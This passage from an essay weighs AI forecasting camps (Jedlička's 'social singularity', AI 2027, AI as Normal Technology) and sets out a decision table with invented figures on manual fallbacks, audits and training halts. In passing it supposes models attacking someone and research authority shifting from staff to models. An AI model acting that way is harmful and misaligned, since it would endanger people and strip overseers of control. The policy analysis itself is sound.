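Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that people in such scenarios hardly react. His other main target is a 2025 scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which smaller harms from AI, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, build up until society collapses. Jedlička accepts that both accounts improve on purely technical forecasts by including politics and culture, but says that all their feedback loops make matters worse, whereas real societies also contain forces that counteract harm.

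Jedlička describes several of these forces. People act on how they interpret a situation, whether or not they are right. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, people who believe AI is taking their jobs may organise against it even if their employer had other reasons for the layoffs. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and the Writers Guild of America demanded protection from AI in 2023. Jedlička thinks today's threatened workers may be better placed to organise because many are highly skilled.

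Others would defend AI, including workers in the AI industry, who would have a material interest in its growth, and perhaps people who had formed close bonds with AI companions. Jedlička imagines "AI-loyalists" in open conflict with movements that want to restrict AI. He also expects countries to differ, with the European Union's tradition of social protection softening the shock and the Chinese state controlling both the technology and the public debate about it. He therefore thinks a single worldwide slide into powerlessness is unlikely.

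Jedlička argues convincingly that people would resist, but not that they would succeed. He concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order for decades. Kulveit and colleagues also considered revolt, and as Jedlička himself reads them, they expect security forces equipped with AI to contain it.

Resistance also requires people to notice that they are losing something. Few of the people accused of fraud in Michigan appealed, and complaints about Robodebt interrupted the scheme only briefly. These cases suggest that resistance can slow a transition without stopping it. The people affected had votes, courts and newspapers, so they probably had a better chance of resisting than the future citizens Kulveit and colleagues describe.

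### Breaks caused by expectation

Jedlička proposes separating the technological singularity from a "social singularity", a break in society that happens because people expect the technological one. Reactions such as protest or slow regulation count only if they become powerful enough to change how people develop, use or govern AI. A social singularity could come before the technological one and might even prevent it, making the prediction self-defeating. Or people might ignore the warnings, and the technological singularity would follow.

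Prognosis is hard to separate from the singularity debate because institutions decide whether to automate AI research, and their decisions depend partly on what they expect to happen. AI 2027 allows for this by assuming no deliberate slowdown. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI able to take over AI research has a 60 percent chance of arriving next year without a slowdown and a 10 percent chance with one. If the chance of a slowdown is 30 percent, the overall chance of arrival is 45 percent. To work that out, a forecaster needs to know about politics as well as AI.

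Jedlička doesn't specify how large a reaction has to be, which makes his term difficult to apply. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since published a second essay on pacing AI development, with a five-part plan for legislation, according to thezvi's *AI #197*. The signatories and Amodei were responding to what they expected AI to become, but a petition or an essay doesn't by itself change what laboratories do. A company that paused training after its models had attacked someone would not be a clear case either, because it would be reacting to an event rather than an expectation.

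Jedlička's definition also includes reactions that speed AI up. Investors have funded much of the laboratories' growth because they expect enormous returns from powerful AI, and Fisher and Severini noted that belief in its inevitability encourages governments and companies to race. On a loose reading, a social singularity may already be under way, though in the opposite direction from the revolt he mostly describes. A stricter test would require showing that the people responsible for a particular decision about AI development would have chosen differently if they had not expected a singularity.

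Expecting the singularity can also change an institution that has no influence over AI development. In *Artificial Intelligence as Monism*, Hassani (2026) warns less about the singularity than about its "premature assumption". Institutions that treat AI as if it already had comprehensive, self-sufficient intelligence may let it make important decisions without proper checks, even though the systems are still limited and brittle. This warning doesn't depend on Hassani's wider and much more contentious thesis that AI and what it models are the same in essence.

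Belief in a singularity can cause an institutional transition even if no singularity ever happens. For example, an agency that expects superintelligence within two years might stop training caseworkers. If a tenth of its caseworkers leave each year, only 59 out of 100 will remain after five years. If superintelligence has not arrived by then, the agency will be relying on ordinary software with too few people to check it. An investigator can diagnose this transition without sharing the agency's belief, but may have to mention the belief to explain why the agency acted as it did.

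### What both camps would do

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) is a joint statement in which the two camps tried to find out how much their disagreement matters for policy. They agree that AI will remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, meaning AI that can do virtually everything people do, just as well but faster and more cheaply. They also agree that the world would not be normal if strong AGI arrived within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a laboratory could build it without a long process of learning from the real world, while Kokotajlo and his AI 2027 co-authors think it will more likely than not arrive within ten years.

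They also agreed on some policies. According to the statement in Asterisk, they think current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons and government decision-making. They want independent auditors to examine the most advanced AI, developers to report on their safety measures, whistleblowers to have better protection, and governments to build up their own expertise. Both camps think the spread of AI products through the economy is generally good, but that rapid improvement in secret could be catastrophic.

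The agreement leaves some gaps. The statement says that AI must not make important decisions, but it doesn't explain how to distinguish them from routine ones such as speeding fines. AI 2027 would also consider handing over important decisions later, if developers could rigorously show that the AI was safe. And the statement proposes audits only of AI developers, though the same reasoning would support auditing a benefits office's automated refusals.

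Later events help test whether policy recommendations can be separated from forecasts. In November 2025 both camps thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the AI 2027 camp agreed "only barely". A year later, the AI 2027 camp saw a substantial chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The two camps' agreement about the near future had largely broken down, but nothing in METR's findings gave either camp a reason to stop wanting audits or government expertise.

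Narayanan and Kapoor now disagree with the AI 2027 authors about stronger measures, and may always have. The AI 2027 authors now call for an industry-wide pause or a substantial slowdown, ideally followed by an international agreement. In a May 2026 essay listed in *At a glance*, an index of their essays, Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether AI risks require extraordinary government intervention, and in the subtitle they urge readers not to "skip the hard work of AI governance".

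### Three measures in three futures

A decision table shows which measures depend on the forecast. Nobody has published reliable costs for these measures, so the numbers are invented. Each entry is a measure's benefits minus its costs, divided by its costs. An entry of +3 means the benefits are four times the cost, and −1 means the measure has no benefit.

The last two columns average the entries, weighted by the probabilities that two imaginary legislators, a sceptic and a believer, give each scenario. The sceptic gives slow diffusion a probability of 85 percent, fast steady progress 10 percent and a runaway 5 percent. The believer gives them 20, 40 and 40 percent.

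| Measure | Slow diffusion | Fast steady progress | Runaway improvement | Sceptic's average | Believer's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a manual fallback | +1 | +3 | −1 | +1.10 | +1.00 |
| Audit automated decisions | +2 | +4 | +1 | +2.15 | +2.40 |
| Halt frontier training | −1 | 0 | +9 | −0.40 | +3.40 |

A manual fallback means keeping enough trained staff and working procedures to do without the software. It helps whenever a system fails or an agency wants to withdraw it, which would happen more often if AI changed quickly. Even if the fallback would be useless in a runaway, as the table assumes, both legislators should want it, and nobody who accepts the table's entries should reject it unless they think a runaway is more likely than not. Sahoo would go further by protecting the budgets of institutions that plan for the long term and by reserving some major decisions for people,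 accepting that this is inefficient. The table supports such spending only while its benefits exceed its cost.

Auditing is worth doing in all three futures, so the choice doesn't depend on how likely each one is. Even in a runaway, audits correct mistakes that are already happening. The people whom Michigan's agency wrongly accused of fraud would have benefited from an earlier audit however AI developed afterwards.

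The value of a halt, by contrast, depends on how AI develops. Under slow diffusion, a halt gives up the benefits of better AI and gains nothing in return. Under fast steady progress, it gives institutions time to adapt, which is assumed in the table to be worth as much as the benefits given up. In a runaway, it averts a loss ten times as large as those benefits. The sceptic therefore opposes a halt and the believer supports one, although they agree about every entry in the table. If the sceptic kept her probability of fast steady progress at 10 percent, she would support a halt once she thought a runaway more than 9 percent likely.

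As with any precaution, the two could also disagree about the size of the loss and whether a halt would prevent it. The believer should oppose a halt if she thinks it has less than about a 23 percent chance of working. Smith's doubt that anyone could stop AI progress altogether therefore matters a good deal, even to someone who disagrees with him about everything else.

Narayanan and Kapoor would object to including the last two columns. They argued in July 2024 that probabilities of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. If they are right, readers can't use the table to decide whether to halt AI training. This wouldn't affect the case for auditing, which doesn't rely on those probabilities.

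Thezvi similarly argues that any plan is bad if it needs more time than a fast forecast allows, or if it assumes everything will happen in 2027 and has no fallback. By that standard, a halt should have an end date or a condition for ending it, and an agency should not count on having ten years to train its auditors.

### Dividing the effort

People can agree that several measures are worth taking and still disagree about which to take first. The table shows that audits and fallbacks are worthwhile, but if a legislature had time for only one technology bill this year, the sceptic would start with audits and the believer with a halt. A year spent on benefits offices could be one of the last in which a halt was possible, if the believer is right. But if the sceptic is right, spending the year negotiating a halt would leave thousands of wrong benefits decisions in place for no gain.

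Setting the singularity aside to concentrate on institutions is not quite neutral. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend working mainly on how people deploy AI because they think its development matters less. Anyone who puts all their effort into institutions is acting as if that were true, even if they claim to have no opinion.

*Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) argues that work on institutions and work on the arms race depend on each other. It calls for arrangements in which people keep meaningful control over their lives alongside AI, and for enough stability among rival powers to build them. An arms race might undo a government's work on its own offices, but if the government worked only on the arms race, its officials might stop making decisions in the meantime.

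An audit of who or what directs an AI company's research would show whether authority had passed from its staff to its models. It would also help show whether AI was speeding up its own development. Sceptics and believers in the singularity could both support such an audit, and its results might bring their probability estimates closer together.
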